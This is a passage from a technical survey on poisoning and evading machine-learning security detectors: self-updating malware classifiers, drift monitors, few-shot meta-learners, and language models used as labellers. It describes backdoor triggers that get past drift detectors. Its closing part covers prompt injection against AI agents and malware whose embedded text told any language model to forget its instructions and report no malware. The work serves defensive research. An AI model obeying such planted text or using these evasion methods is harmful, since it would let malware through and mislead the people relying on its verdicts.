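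ADAPT then creates extra training examples by replacing some of a file's features with those of other files that have the same label, and discards any example for which the model's prediction changes. It also blends pairs of files and their labels, which makes the model less overconfident. The table gives F1 scores for boosted-tree detectors, except for DroidEvolver++, which uses its own models.

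| Test data | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Correct labels every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 0.449 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 0.665 | 0.423 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.608 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

On every dataset, ADAPT did better than a detector without updates. It also did better than a detector given correct labels on the 2018 Windows programs, probably because that detector did not get the extra examples or the blending. But on both Android datasets, ADAPT recovered only about half or less of the performance lost to drift.

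The lower threshold for "malicious" can also raise false alarms. On the older Android apps, the boosted trees' false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, which would be a serious problem for many security products. Alam and colleagues found that ADAPT mislabelled more harmless apps as malicious over time, especially after four years.

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) trains a new labelling model from scratch each month, so that one month's pseudo-labels do not depend on the previous month's. The model trains on the old labelled files and the latest unlabelled ones, with each Windows program converted into a small grey picture of its bytes. The training pushes the model to rely on properties that old and new files share. The method keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is at least 95% confident and the file is not an outlier among files with the same verdict. A second model then trains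 on the pseudo-labels that were kept, using maps of how each program's blocks of code lead to one another.

On malware from 2024, the filter kept 61% of the files and raised pseudo-label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. Although nearly one in eight of the remaining labels was wrong, the final detector averaged 82% accuracy, within four percentage points of detectors retrained with correct labels.

These results may somewhat overstate performance, because the harmless programs had no dates and the researchers assumed that harmless software hardly changes. LFreeDA also needs roughly 244 files for each label, according to Li and Bertino. In a test on seven malware families and harmless files, where most groups had fewer files than that, its accuracy was only 52.9%.

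None of the three studies tested a poisoning attack. Li and Bertino disguised malware with an encryption tool, which reduced accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, but did not try to corrupt the training data. In *ADAPT*, Alam and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant files that make the detector reinforce its own mistakes, but they leave defences to future work.

Methods that resist accidental errors may not resist deliberate poisoning. All three rely on the model's confidence, and interpolation poisoning works by making a model confident in a wrong label. The unequal thresholds in MORPH and ADAPT would probably make it harder to get malware accepted as "benign", because it would have to look more convincingly harmless than many real harmless files. But they might make it easier to cause false alarms by getting harmless files accepted as "malicious".

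### Picking files for people to check

A few correct labels can greatly improve a detector if they belong to the right files. In *ADAPT*, Alam and colleagues gave a detector 50 correct labels a month for the 2020 and 2021 Android apps. The F1 score was 0.625 when they chose the files at random and 0.813 when they chose the files that the detector classified with the least confidence. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised the score only to 0.817. The absolute scores need some caution, because the same kind of detector reached only 0.683 in the other experiment, even with correct labels for every file.

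Human labels can also make pseudo-labels safer. Alam and colleagues alternated between months with 100 human labels and months with MORPH updates, and performance was comparable to using human labels every month.

Choosing the files a detector is least sure about misses those it misclassifies with high confidence. Some systems therefore add a drift detector, a separate program that looks for files unlike the training data, regardless of the malware detector's verdict. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

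CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from it. The training also pushes files with the same label close together and files with different labels apart. The short list works like coordinates on a map, on which harmless and malicious files each form a cluster. For each label i, CADE computes

> aᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / (b mᵢ),

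where dᵢ is the new file's distance from the centre of cluster i, mᵢ is the median distance for the training files in that cluster, and b is a constant. The file's drift score is its lowest aᵢ, so a file counts as drifting only if it fits neither cluster.

Suppose b is 1 and the median distance is 2 in the benign cluster and 1 in the malicious one. A file 3 from the benign centre and 6 from the malicious centre has values of 0.5 and 5, so its drift score is 0.5. A file 8 from both centres has values of 3 and 7, so its drift score is 3 and it ranks higher for review.

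Transcendent compares files by rank instead. For each label, it computes a value p, the share of training files with that label that fit the label no better than the new file does. It then combines the p for the predicted label with the highest p for any other label:

> s = p(predicted) × (1 − p(other)).

A low s means the file is unusual. If a file has the verdict "benign" and fits that label better than 40% of the harmless training files do, and fits "malicious" better than 5% of the malicious ones do, s is 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38. If the two shares are 2% and 1%, s is about 0.02 and the file goes to an analyst.

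In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, fit depends on how far a file lies from a line dividing benign files from malicious ones. An unusual file far out on the benign side therefore counts as a very good fit, whereas CADE would flag it for being far from the benign centre. An attacker may need different changes to get past each method.

### Getting past both the detector and the review

In this study, an attack on a piece of malware succeeds only if the malware detector labels it benign and the drift detector does not select it for inspection. The drift detector selects 500 files from one month of new files, so people would inspect about 8% of the 6,212 Windows programs and about 12% of the 4,103 Android apps.

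The attacker plants a backdoor by uploading harmless programs that carry a trigger, as in the experiments by Severi and colleagues. The attacker knows a tenth of the original training files and uses them to build a substitute model and design the trigger. People correctly label the uploaded programs benign, and both the malware detector and the drift detector then train on them.

This attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs, which must look unusual enough to the drift detector to be chosen for the new training set. Retraining on them is supposed to make the trigger familiar, so that malware with the same trigger later looks ordinary enough to avoid inspection.

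The malware detector alone was easy to poison. The next table shows the share of trigger-carrying malware that it labelled benign before and after training on poisoned files. The researchers derived the trigger from a substitute malware detector. For Windows, the attacker could change only 17 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and only by a limited amount. The researchers used 1,000 poisoned files for Windows and 4,000 for Android.

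| Size of the trigger | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, limit of 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, limit of 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, limit of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

The largest triggers got nearly all malware past the detectors even without poisoning, so they worked mainly as ordinary evasion. Those results are weak evidence of how much a backdoor helps an attacker who could simply disguise the malware. Poisoning made a clearer difference with smaller triggers, particularly on Android.

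When Yang and colleagues added the drift detector CADE, however, the share of malware that got past both it and the malware detector sometimes fell as the number of poisoned files increased. The same happened with Transcendent when it used the same kind of autoencoder as CADE.

They attribute this to the rebuilding step. The autoencoder has to rebuild every poisoned program from its short list of numbers, so it must give different programs different positions on the map. Room near the centre of the benign cluster is limited, so as the number of poisoned programs grows, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards, including malware. The malware then looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst.

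Measurements of these distances support the explanation, at least for small autoencoders. With a list of eight numbers and a trigger designed on a similar autoencoder, the average distance of the Windows malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a list of 128 numbers, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. For Android malware, which has many more features, the distance grew even with the longer list when the trigger was designed on an autoencoder.

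Bigger triggers could also backfire. They fooled the malware detector more often but created combinations of features that CADE had never seen, so an attacker can't assume that more poison or a stronger trigger is better. This is not much of a defence, though, because an attacker could use fewer poisoned files. As few as 100 were enough to get between 87% and 100% of the Windows malware past the malware detector alone.

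Some of the experiment's assumptions favour the attacker. Every file added in retraining was poisoned, whereas a real update would also include ordinary new files that might dilute the poison. The Android attacker could add any of 16,978 features to an app without breaking it. The researchers measured success on malware from the original training set, although they found similar results for evasion with newer malware. However, the attacker got no help from wrong labels, because the people checking files never made a mistake. A company that relied on pseudo-labels might be easier to attack.

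### When evasion becomes poisoning

Self-poisoning, deliberate poisoning and evasion can all let malware through, but they need different remedies. Better filtering or a few correct labels may stop self-poisoning. A deliberate attacker can get around these remedies by choosing files that pass the filter or, as with Yang and colleagues' trigger, files whose labels are correct. Evasion leaves the detector unchanged, so cleaning the training data does not help against it.

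Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested evasion attacks against AdvDA, a detector that adapts to new malware using a few correct labels. An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could directly change the numbers describing each file evaded it every time. A more realistic attacker, who could see only the detector's scores and had to keep the malware working, succeeded 13% of the time.

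Training on altered files reduced these rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other. Altering the older training files as well reduced the second rate further, to 3.2%, but cut detection of ordinary malware by 32% to 44%.

If a detector trains on its own predictions, malware that evades it can also poison it. The detector labels the disguised malware "benign" and adds it to the next round of training, where it may help similar files evade detection, even though the attacker never touched the training data. A separate labelling model can interrupt this process. LFreeDA's best version uses AdvDA as its final detector but takes its pseudo-labels from the model that processes greyscale images, so malware that fools only the final detector would not automatically enter the training data with a wrong label.

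## Poisoning systems that learn from a few examples

When labels are scarce, self-updating detectors generate their own, while meta-learning tries to get more out of a few correct ones. An attacker can tamper with those few labelled files, called the support set, or with the practice tasks the model trained on beforehand. Researchers have tested both attacks, but nearly always on images.

### Two ways to learn from a few examples

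Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, looks for a starting point from which a model can learn any of many tasks in a few small steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write the inner loop as

> θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters at the starting point, Lᵢ is the error on the support set of task i, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The outer loop tests each adapted model θᵢ′ on other examples from its task, then moves the starting point:

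> θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The sum runs over the practice tasks, and β is another step size. The outer loop changes θ based on the error after the inner step, so it favours parameters that are easy to adapt, even if they do badly on every task before that step.

Suppose a detector has only one parameter, its cutoff, and its error on a task is the squared distance from the best cutoff for that task. Two practice tasks have best cutoffs of 4 and 8. With α at 0.25, one inner step moves the cutoff halfway to the value that best fits the support set. The outer loop settles on a starting point of 6. One step from there gives 5 for the first task and 7 for the second. If an attacker changes the first task's support set so that 10 fits it best, the same step moves the cutoff from 6 to 8, away from the task's best cutoff of 4, even though the starting point is unchanged.

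*MeLeMaD* (2025) describes a malware detector trained with these two loops and calls the adapted models "few-shot learners". *A Hybrid Approach to Malware Detection* (2026) combines MAML with an autoencoder and tests the resulting detector with 1 to 50 examples. With one example, the detector flagged 806 of 1,000 malicious files and 55 of 1,000 harmless ones. That 5.5% false positive rate is far too high for most security products, even without an attacker.

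Prototypical networks adapt without any training steps. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use a neural network f to turn each example into a point, and take the average of each class's support examples as its prototype:

> cₖ = (1/K) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the K support examples of class k.

The probability that a new example x belongs to class k is then

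> p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ)), summed over all classes j,

where d is usually the squared distance. In practice, x gets the label of the nearest prototype. Training uses many practice tasks with randomly chosen classes, and adjusts f to raise the probability of the correct answer. When a new class arrives, f stays the same and the system only has to compute a new average. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey, lists intrusion detectors based on both MAML and prototypical networks.

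### One bad example among one, five or fifty

Suppose f puts every benign file at 0 on a line and every malicious file at 10, so the boundary between the two labels is at 5. An attacker gets a file that f puts at 8 into the support set with the label "benign". The file could be malware with a wrong label, or a harmless program that the attacker built to resemble malware.

With one example per class, this file alone determines the benign average, and the boundary moves to 9. With five examples per class, the other four benign files are at 0, so the average is 1.6 and the boundary is at 5.8. With fifty, the average is 0.16 and the boundary is at 5.08. With K examples per class, the boundary is at 5 + 4/K.

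Even the smaller shift can help an attacker who disguises new malware so that it lands at 5.5. Using squared distances, the clean detector gives this malware a 0.005% chance of being benign, while the detector with one poisoned example in five gives it a 99.4% chance.

An attacker is also less likely to get a poisoned file into a small support set. If 1% of the available "benign" files are poisoned and a company picks at random, a set of five contains a poisoned file about 5% of the time, and a set of fifty about 40% of the time. The average shift in the boundary is 0.04 in both cases, because errors are rarer but more serious with the smaller set.

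An attacker may not need luck to get chosen malicious examples into the support set. When a new malware family appears, its author has written every file that an analyst could choose. If the first five files land at 16, the malicious average is 16 and the boundary moves to 8, so later variants at 7 pass as benign even though every label in the support set is correct. This attack appears to be untested, and the malware author would have to know roughly how f places files.

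### Slightly altered pictures

In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the support sets of trained meta-learners. Each task's support set had 25 labelled pictures, five from each of five classes. The attacker knew everything about the model and could slightly alter a few of the pictures, but could not change their labels.

For an availability attack, the attacker chooses the alterations that maximise

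> Σ L(F(x; φ′), y), summed over the clean support pictures.

φ′ stands for the parameters the model reaches by adapting to the altered set, F(x; φ′) is its answer for picture x, and y is the correct label. The attacker would rather maximise the error on future test pictures but does not have them, so the clean support pictures stand in. One limit applies to the number of altered pictures and another to the change in each pixel.

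This is a version of the nested problem that every poisoning attacker faces, but it takes much less computation to solve because MAML took at most ten steps in these tests. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the error through all of those steps and adjust it accordingly. Xu and colleagues chose which pictures to alter one at a time, each time adding the one that did the most harm.

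The table shows MAML's average accuracy on mini-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs. The columns give the number of adaptation steps. Xu and colleagues counted only tasks on which the clean model scored above 55%.

| Altered pictures out of 25 | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
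| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. With ten altered pictures, the model did slightly worse than one that started from random parameters, so the attack cancelled out the benefit of meta-training. Random noise of the same size hardly affected accuracy, which shows that the damage came from the careful choice of alterations. Taking more steps made the model somewhat harder to attack.

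The attack was less effective on the Omniglot dataset of handwritten characters, where the clean model was at least 99% accurate. One altered picture reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points, while ten reduced it to between 61% and 64%.

In a targeted version, the attacker tried to stop the model from recognising one class. When the attacker altered all five of that class's example pictures, the model recognised only about 10% of the class's test pictures. Altering another class's pictures also worked against MAML, especially when MAML took one step. For example, tampering with pictures of dogs could make the model miss cats.

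This indirect attack had almost no effect on prototypical networks. An altered support example changes only its own class's average, and the small alterations evidently did not move that average far enough for the network to assign another class's pictures to it. Averaging each class separately may protect a two-label malware detector less, because moving the benign average towards malware changes which malware the detector labels benign.

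### Poison that depends on knowing the model

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of the victim's model. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) also tested poison on models other than the one used to make it. Their main target was Simple CNAPs, which compares pictures with class averages but also adjusts its feature network to each task.

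Their attacker alters all the poisoned pictures together, so that the alterations can reinforce one another. The attacker looks for changes δ that maximise

> L(f(x\*, g(x + δ, y)), y\*),

where g adapts the model to the altered support pictures x + δ with their correct labels y, and f then classifies a separate set of pictures x\* whose labels are y\*. The researchers measured success on further pictures that the attacker had not used.

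For comparison, the researchers made ordinary adversarial examples by altering pictures one at a time until an already adapted model misclassified them. They then put these pictures into the support set with their correct labels. This method takes less computation because the attacker does not have to work through the adaptation.

When the attacker knew the model, joint crafting was far more effective. The next table gives the model's accuracy when the attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class and changed each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

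| Test pictures | No attack | Ordinary examples | Jointly crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 50.6% | 8.9% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |

The advantage disappeared on other models, even though they were closely related to the first. The following table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs with pixel changes of up to 10%. The second model is the same as the first but has extra layers that adapt its feature network to each task. The third has a separately trained feature network.

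| Model under attack | No attack | Ordinary examples | Jointly crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used to make the poison | 54.1% | 50.9% | 16.0% |
| Same network with adaptive layers | 58.1% | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| Separately trained network | 45.7% | 35.7% | 41.8% |

The jointly crafted images did less damage than the ordinary ones on both other models. Oddly, the ordinary images did more damage to those models than to the one they came from. In a CIFAR-100 test with half of the support set altered, the two attacks were about equally effective against the separately trained network.

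Oldewage and colleagues suspected that the joint attack had overfitted to one model. They tried starting from ordinary adversarial examples, varying the clean pictures during crafting, and randomly switching off parts of the model. None of these gave joint crafting a clear advantage. Relabelling the attacker's support set with the victim's answers helped more, and the jointly crafted pictures then reduced accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%. But ordinary adversarial examples made with the same information reduced it to 21.4%.

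The poison transferred well when the attacker altered the entire support set so heavily that anyone could see the changes. Oldewage and colleagues conclude that poor transfer prevents their attack from being used in real life, since attackers rarely know a model's internal workings.

Security may be a partial exception, because an attacker can get a copy of any detector that runs on customers' computers. The attacker would still need to know how the company adapts the detector to new malware families. Against a detector on a company's servers, ordinary adversarial examples would probably work as well as jointly crafted ones, though neither study altered programs that had to keep working afterwards.

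### Planting a backdoor in five examples

Planting a backdoor is difficult with so few examples. A model that learns the trigger from one poisoned picture among five may fail to learn what the class looks like. People can also easily spot a wrong label or a strange patch among 25 pictures.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, assumed that the victim has a trustworthy pre-trained model but collects the support set from doubtful sources. They compared a new attack, FLBA, with seven earlier ones, three of which are in the table. BadNet and Blended change labels, while TUAP keeps them correct but leaves the trigger visible. TUAP cannot directly attack prototypical networks because it needs a trained classifier. An attack succeeds when a picture with the trigger gets the attacker's chosen label, which happens about 20% of the time by chance.

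| Attack | MAML, success | MAML, clean accuracy | Prototypical, success | Prototypical, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 69.9% |
| BadNet | 50.4% | 53.6% | 20.6% | 49.9% |
| Blended | 65.6% | 54.3% | 21.1% | 50.5% |
| TUAP | 77.1% | 58.6% | – | – |
| FLBA | 81.2% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 61.6% |

FLBA first designs a trigger that moves any picture's features as far as possible from their original position. It then slightly alters the support pictures of the chosen class so that their features move towards those of pictures with the trigger, and alters all the others so that their features move away. The trigger never appears in the support set, every label is correct, and no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

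The attack also worked against Baseline++, a method that trains a new final layer on the support set, succeeding 77% of the time with one example per class. Training the poisoned model further on clean pictures did not remove the backdoor. After ten passes through a new support set, the attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues write that the earlier attacks failed. This is true for prototypical networks but overstated for MAML, where TUAP performed almost as well as their own attack, FLBA. FLBA requires a copy of the victim's pre-trained model and control of the entire support set.

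A malware author would rarely have that much control. They write the malicious examples of a new family, but a backdoor that makes malware look benign depends mainly on the benign examples, which a company can take from files it has already vetted.

### Checking whether the examples agree

A support set is small enough for an expert to inspect every file, but poisoned files with correct labels and slight alterations could still escape notice. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) proposed an automatic check for poisoned pictures in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*. Their attacker altered all five pictures of one class, and the poison kept working when the researchers changed the other classes in the task.

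They noticed that the model represented the altered pictures as unusually similar to one another. They held back one of the five and had the model classify it using the other four. Two of the three types of model correctly classified the held-back picture at least 98% of the time when it was poisoned, compared with 68% to 88% when it was clean.

The check tests how easily this agreement breaks. It puts the four remaining pictures through a filter that should remove fine alterations but keep the content, then computes

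> U = ‖h(r(S), q) − h(S, q)‖₁.

S is the set of four pictures, q is the one held back, r is the filter, and h gives the model's scores for q. U adds up the absolute changes in those scores. Filtering a clean set should barely change the scores, so a high U suggests poison.

The best filter was an autoencoder trained to rebuild pictures without changing the features that the model uses. Tan and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a poisoned set gets a higher U than a clean one, which was between 94% and 99.9% across three types of model, two datasets and two attacks. These figures do not show how many false alarms a particular cutoff would produce.

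Detection was weaker when only one of the five pictures was poisoned, partly because the check might hold that picture back and filter only clean ones. The attack was also weaker in that case. Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and designed the alterations to survive it.

For malware, a defender would need a filter that removes an attacker's changes from a list of features but keeps legitimate differences between programs. Even that filter might miss a malicious file labelled "benign", because this attack does not require subtle changes to the file.

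*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) aims to guarantee robustness rather than detect poisoning. It assumes an attacker who knows the model and the data and can change the content or labels of up to T support examples in any way.

### Backdoors in the starting point

An attacker who poisons the practice tasks can affect everyone who later adapts the model. This is a particular risk in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each trains on its own examples and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them.

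*Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) tested this with four participants, one of them malicious. It used Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile adapts the model to several practice tasks separately, averages the adapted models, and moves the starting point part of the way towards that average.

The attacker's practice tasks included pictures with a trigger and a false label. In the mini-ImageNet test, for example, pictures of a sailing boat with the trigger had the label "arctic fox". The attacker took part in only one round and multiplied its changes by three to outweigh those of the honest participants.

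On Omniglot, after a single poisoned update, the model gave the attacker's label to 77% of new pictures with the trigger, while accuracy on other tasks stayed above 98%. After 50 more rounds of honest training, the backdoor still worked half the time. On mini-ImageNet, the success rate on new pictures was 55% after the attack and 48% after another 100 rounds. The attack was easier to notice there, because accuracy on other tasks fell from about 60% to 50%.

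Adapting the model to a clean support set did not remove the backdoor either. Chen and colleagues increased the number of adaptation steps from 50 to 500, and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Omniglot. When the support set included correctly labelled pictures of the class the attacker had mislabelled, the success rate fell by about 10% on Omniglot and 20% on mini-ImageNet.

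The backdoor can work only if the victim's task includes the attacker's chosen label, in this case arctic fox. The experiments show that a backdoor can still work in a new task if the target class is familiar, but they don't show what happens when all the classes are new. Malware detectors may be more exposed, because nearly every malware detection task includes the label "benign".

As a defence, Chen and colleagues took the final decision away from the shared model. Each participant instead compares a new picture x with its own support examples:

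> y = Σ a(x, xᵢ)yᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the label of support example xᵢ, and the weight a(x, xᵢ) is larger when the pictures x and xᵢ are more alike. This design is called a matching network. Snell and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a prototypical network when there is one example per class. The participant also blends the shared parameters with random ones in a 30:70 ratio and trains the result on clean examples.

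The defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%, the level of chance. When the support set included correctly labelled pictures of the mislabelled class, the rate fell to nearly zero on Omniglot and about 10% on mini-ImageNet. Accuracy on other tasks stayed above 96% on Omniglot, but on mini-ImageNet the defence lowered it from about 50% to about 35%. The defence also relies on a clean support set, so it would not help a company whose few labelled files were poisoned too.

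A company that trains alone could still get poisoned practice tasks if it takes family labels from antivirus votes. Label spoofing can assign a harmless app to a chosen malware family, and many families are so small that a handful of spoofed files could dominate a family's practice task. Training uses many tasks, though, and nobody seems to have measured how much a few poisoned ones would move the starting point.

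### A web-attack detector with five minutes of data

Most evidence on poisoning few-shot systems still comes from images. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no poisoning test of a few-shot malware or intrusion detector. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) is the closest recent work, but it considers label flipping in a detector that is not few-shot. That detector stores old examples and reuses them in later updates, so one bad label can affect every later version.

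In *Learning from Limited Heterogeneous Training Data*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning on a meta-learned security system. Their detector, RETSINA, looks for new kinds of attack on websites. It learns to rebuild ordinary web requests from a compressed form and flags any request it rebuilds badly.

The company's firewall in effect labels the training requests, because no person does and the detector treats everything the firewall lets through as normal. Any attack the firewall misses therefore enters the training data as "benign".

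RETSINA first trains on traffic from several websites, using inner and outer loops as MAML does, then adapts to a new site. With five minutes of traffic from a video site, it reached an F1 score of 0.913. ZeroWall, a similar detector without meta-learning, scored 0.711 with the same five minutes and 0.894 with a full day of traffic.

For the poisoning test, Li and colleagues used a commercial scanner to generate attack requests and added them to the training data at 0.1% and 1%. With five minutes of data, both detectors stayed about as accurate as before. With a full day of data, 1% poisoning made both worse, mainly because they missed more attacks.

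The researchers explain that the same percentage means far fewer poisoned requests in a short sample. The dataset held 57.7 million requests to the video site over two days. If traffic was steady, 1% poisoning would mean about 1,000 requests in five minutes and nearly 290,000 in a day. A neural network tends to ignore a few scattered unusual requests, but many of them can form clusters that it learns as normal.

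ZeroWall was just as stable with five minutes of data, so meta-learning was not the reason for this robustness. RETSINA's advantage was good accuracy from such a small sample. The scanner's requests were also ordinary attacks, but an attacker could design requests specifically to mislead the detector. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

They also ran RETSINA on two of the company's live websites for a month, where it found an average of 126 new attack requests a day on one and 218 on the other. On the social network, the versions trained on a full day of data on days 14 and 30 did worse than those trained on five minutes. The researchers traced this to many attack requests that the firewall had missed, and the people who sent them may not have known that they were poisoning a detector.

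Li and colleagues argue that poisoning is impractical partly because few malicious requests get past the firewall, but their own month of live use suggests that this is not true every day.

Their result does not contradict the example on the line, in which poisoning affected the smallest support set most. Li and colleagues kept the percentage of poisoned files fixed, whereas the example kept the number fixed. On the line, poisoning 20% of the benign examples moves the boundary to 5.8 whether there are five or fifty.

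A real attacker can choose how many requests to send and when. Spread over a day, 1,000 attack requests would make up about 0.003% of the video site's traffic, but they would make up about 1% if they all arrived during the five minutes of data collection. Sending 10,000 in those five minutes would raise the share to about 9%, well above any share in the test. A company that trains on short samples could make such an attack harder to time by collecting them at times an outsider cannot predict.

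## Language models as labellers of security data

RETSINA's training labels came from a firewall, which could only block a web request or let it through. A language model can label code, alerts and emails, and a company can train a smaller, cheaper detector on the stored labels. An outsider might corrupt those labels by inserting text meant for the model into an item it is about to label, by tampering with the examples in its instructions, or by poisoning the model before the company adopts it.

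### From a verdict to a training label

Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, does much of the work of a human malware analyst. It examines a program without any information about its origin, in steps that Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes:

1. Automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve a closer look.
2. Other tools reconstruct the order in which the program's blocks of code can run.
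3. The language model works through the program's functions one by one. It calls on further tools, such as decompilers, which turn machine code into something closer to readable source code. Each finding goes into a log called the chain of evidence.
4. A validator can check the claims in the model's report against this log and against statements by human experts.
5. The system writes a final report and classifies the program as malicious or benign.

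In one test, the system correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software but misdescribed one of its functions. The validator flagged that description as unsupported.

Microsoft first tested the system on Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The system classified 90% of them correctly. It found 83% of the malicious drivers, and 98% of the drivers it called malicious were malicious (a precision of 0.98). The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. Precision was 0.89, but the system found only 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

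Together, these figures imply that about 55% of the hard files were malicious. If the system gave a verdict on all of them, it labelled about 3,350 of them benign, and roughly half of those were malware. A company could make some use of the "malicious" verdicts as training labels, but training on the "benign" ones would teach a detector to accept the malware that the company's existing systems find hardest, much as in self-poisoning.

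Microsoft's project page *Project Ire* gives only the driver results and states that the system will become part of Microsoft Defender. Neither account mentions training another detector on the verdicts.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 harmless Windows programs, listing what each program did when it ran. Gemini caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, it would correctly flag 96 files and wrongly flag 871, so nine in ten of its "malicious" labels would be wrong.

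The researchers got better labels by having Gemini write detection rules, which they could test before using. In one case, Gemini called a harmless program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned this criterion into a rule, it flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, so they rejected it. They kept 8,648 of 13,998 rules and asked Gemini for a verdict only when the rules were inconclusive. This combination caught 93.6% of malware, with a false positive rate of 0.24%.

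Most of those files dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini might have been trained on them. However, newly written rules still caught 93.9% of 589 malicious files from 2026. The researchers had no new harmless files to test for false positives.

### A detector trained on GPT-4's labels

CommandSans is a detector trained on stored labels from a language model. It protects AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sorting email, from prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts commands in text the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user.

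*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to mark every passage addressed to an AI in 4,000 text samples. It then trained a much smaller language model to mark such passages, so that a program could delete them before an AI agent saw them. The small model can't follow instructions, so an attacker cannot simply order it to ignore a passage.

The researchers tested CommandSans on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as online banking and booking travel. CommandSans reduced the attack success rate against an agent based on GPT-4o from 34.67% to 5.80%. The rate fell to 3.48% after they added 5,431 artificial samples and varied the text during training. GPT-4's labels were therefore good enough to train a useful detector.

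Das and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand in each labelling run and found that, on average, fewer than 5% were mislabelled. This kind of check is better for measuring ordinary mistakes than for detecting a small attack. If an attacker had corrupted 0.5% of the labels, a random sample of 100 would contain no corrupted labels about 61% of the time.

During development, the researchers also compared the detector's answers with GPT-4's labels on other text. As with pseudo-labels, this comparison can't reveal errors that the detector learned from its labeller. The AgentDojo results are better evidence because they measure whether attacks succeed.

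Labels from language models can also be wrong without an attacker. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, list inaccurate labels among nine pitfalls of security research that uses language models. They warn that an answer may look correct but contain subtle errors, and that slightly rewording an instruction can change the answer. A single model name can also cover several versions, so labels made months apart may be inconsistent. All 72 papers they reviewed had at least one of the nine pitfalls, although inaccurate labels were not among the five most common.

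### Malware that addresses the model

A language model receives its instructions together with the item to be labelled, and malware authors have begun to exploit this. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the program that told any language model to forget its earlier instructions and reply that it had detected no malware.

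The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions in it. Skynet also seemed unfinished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motives.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a later piece of Mac malware that used a more elaborate approach. The malware can steal browser data and stored passwords and give its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

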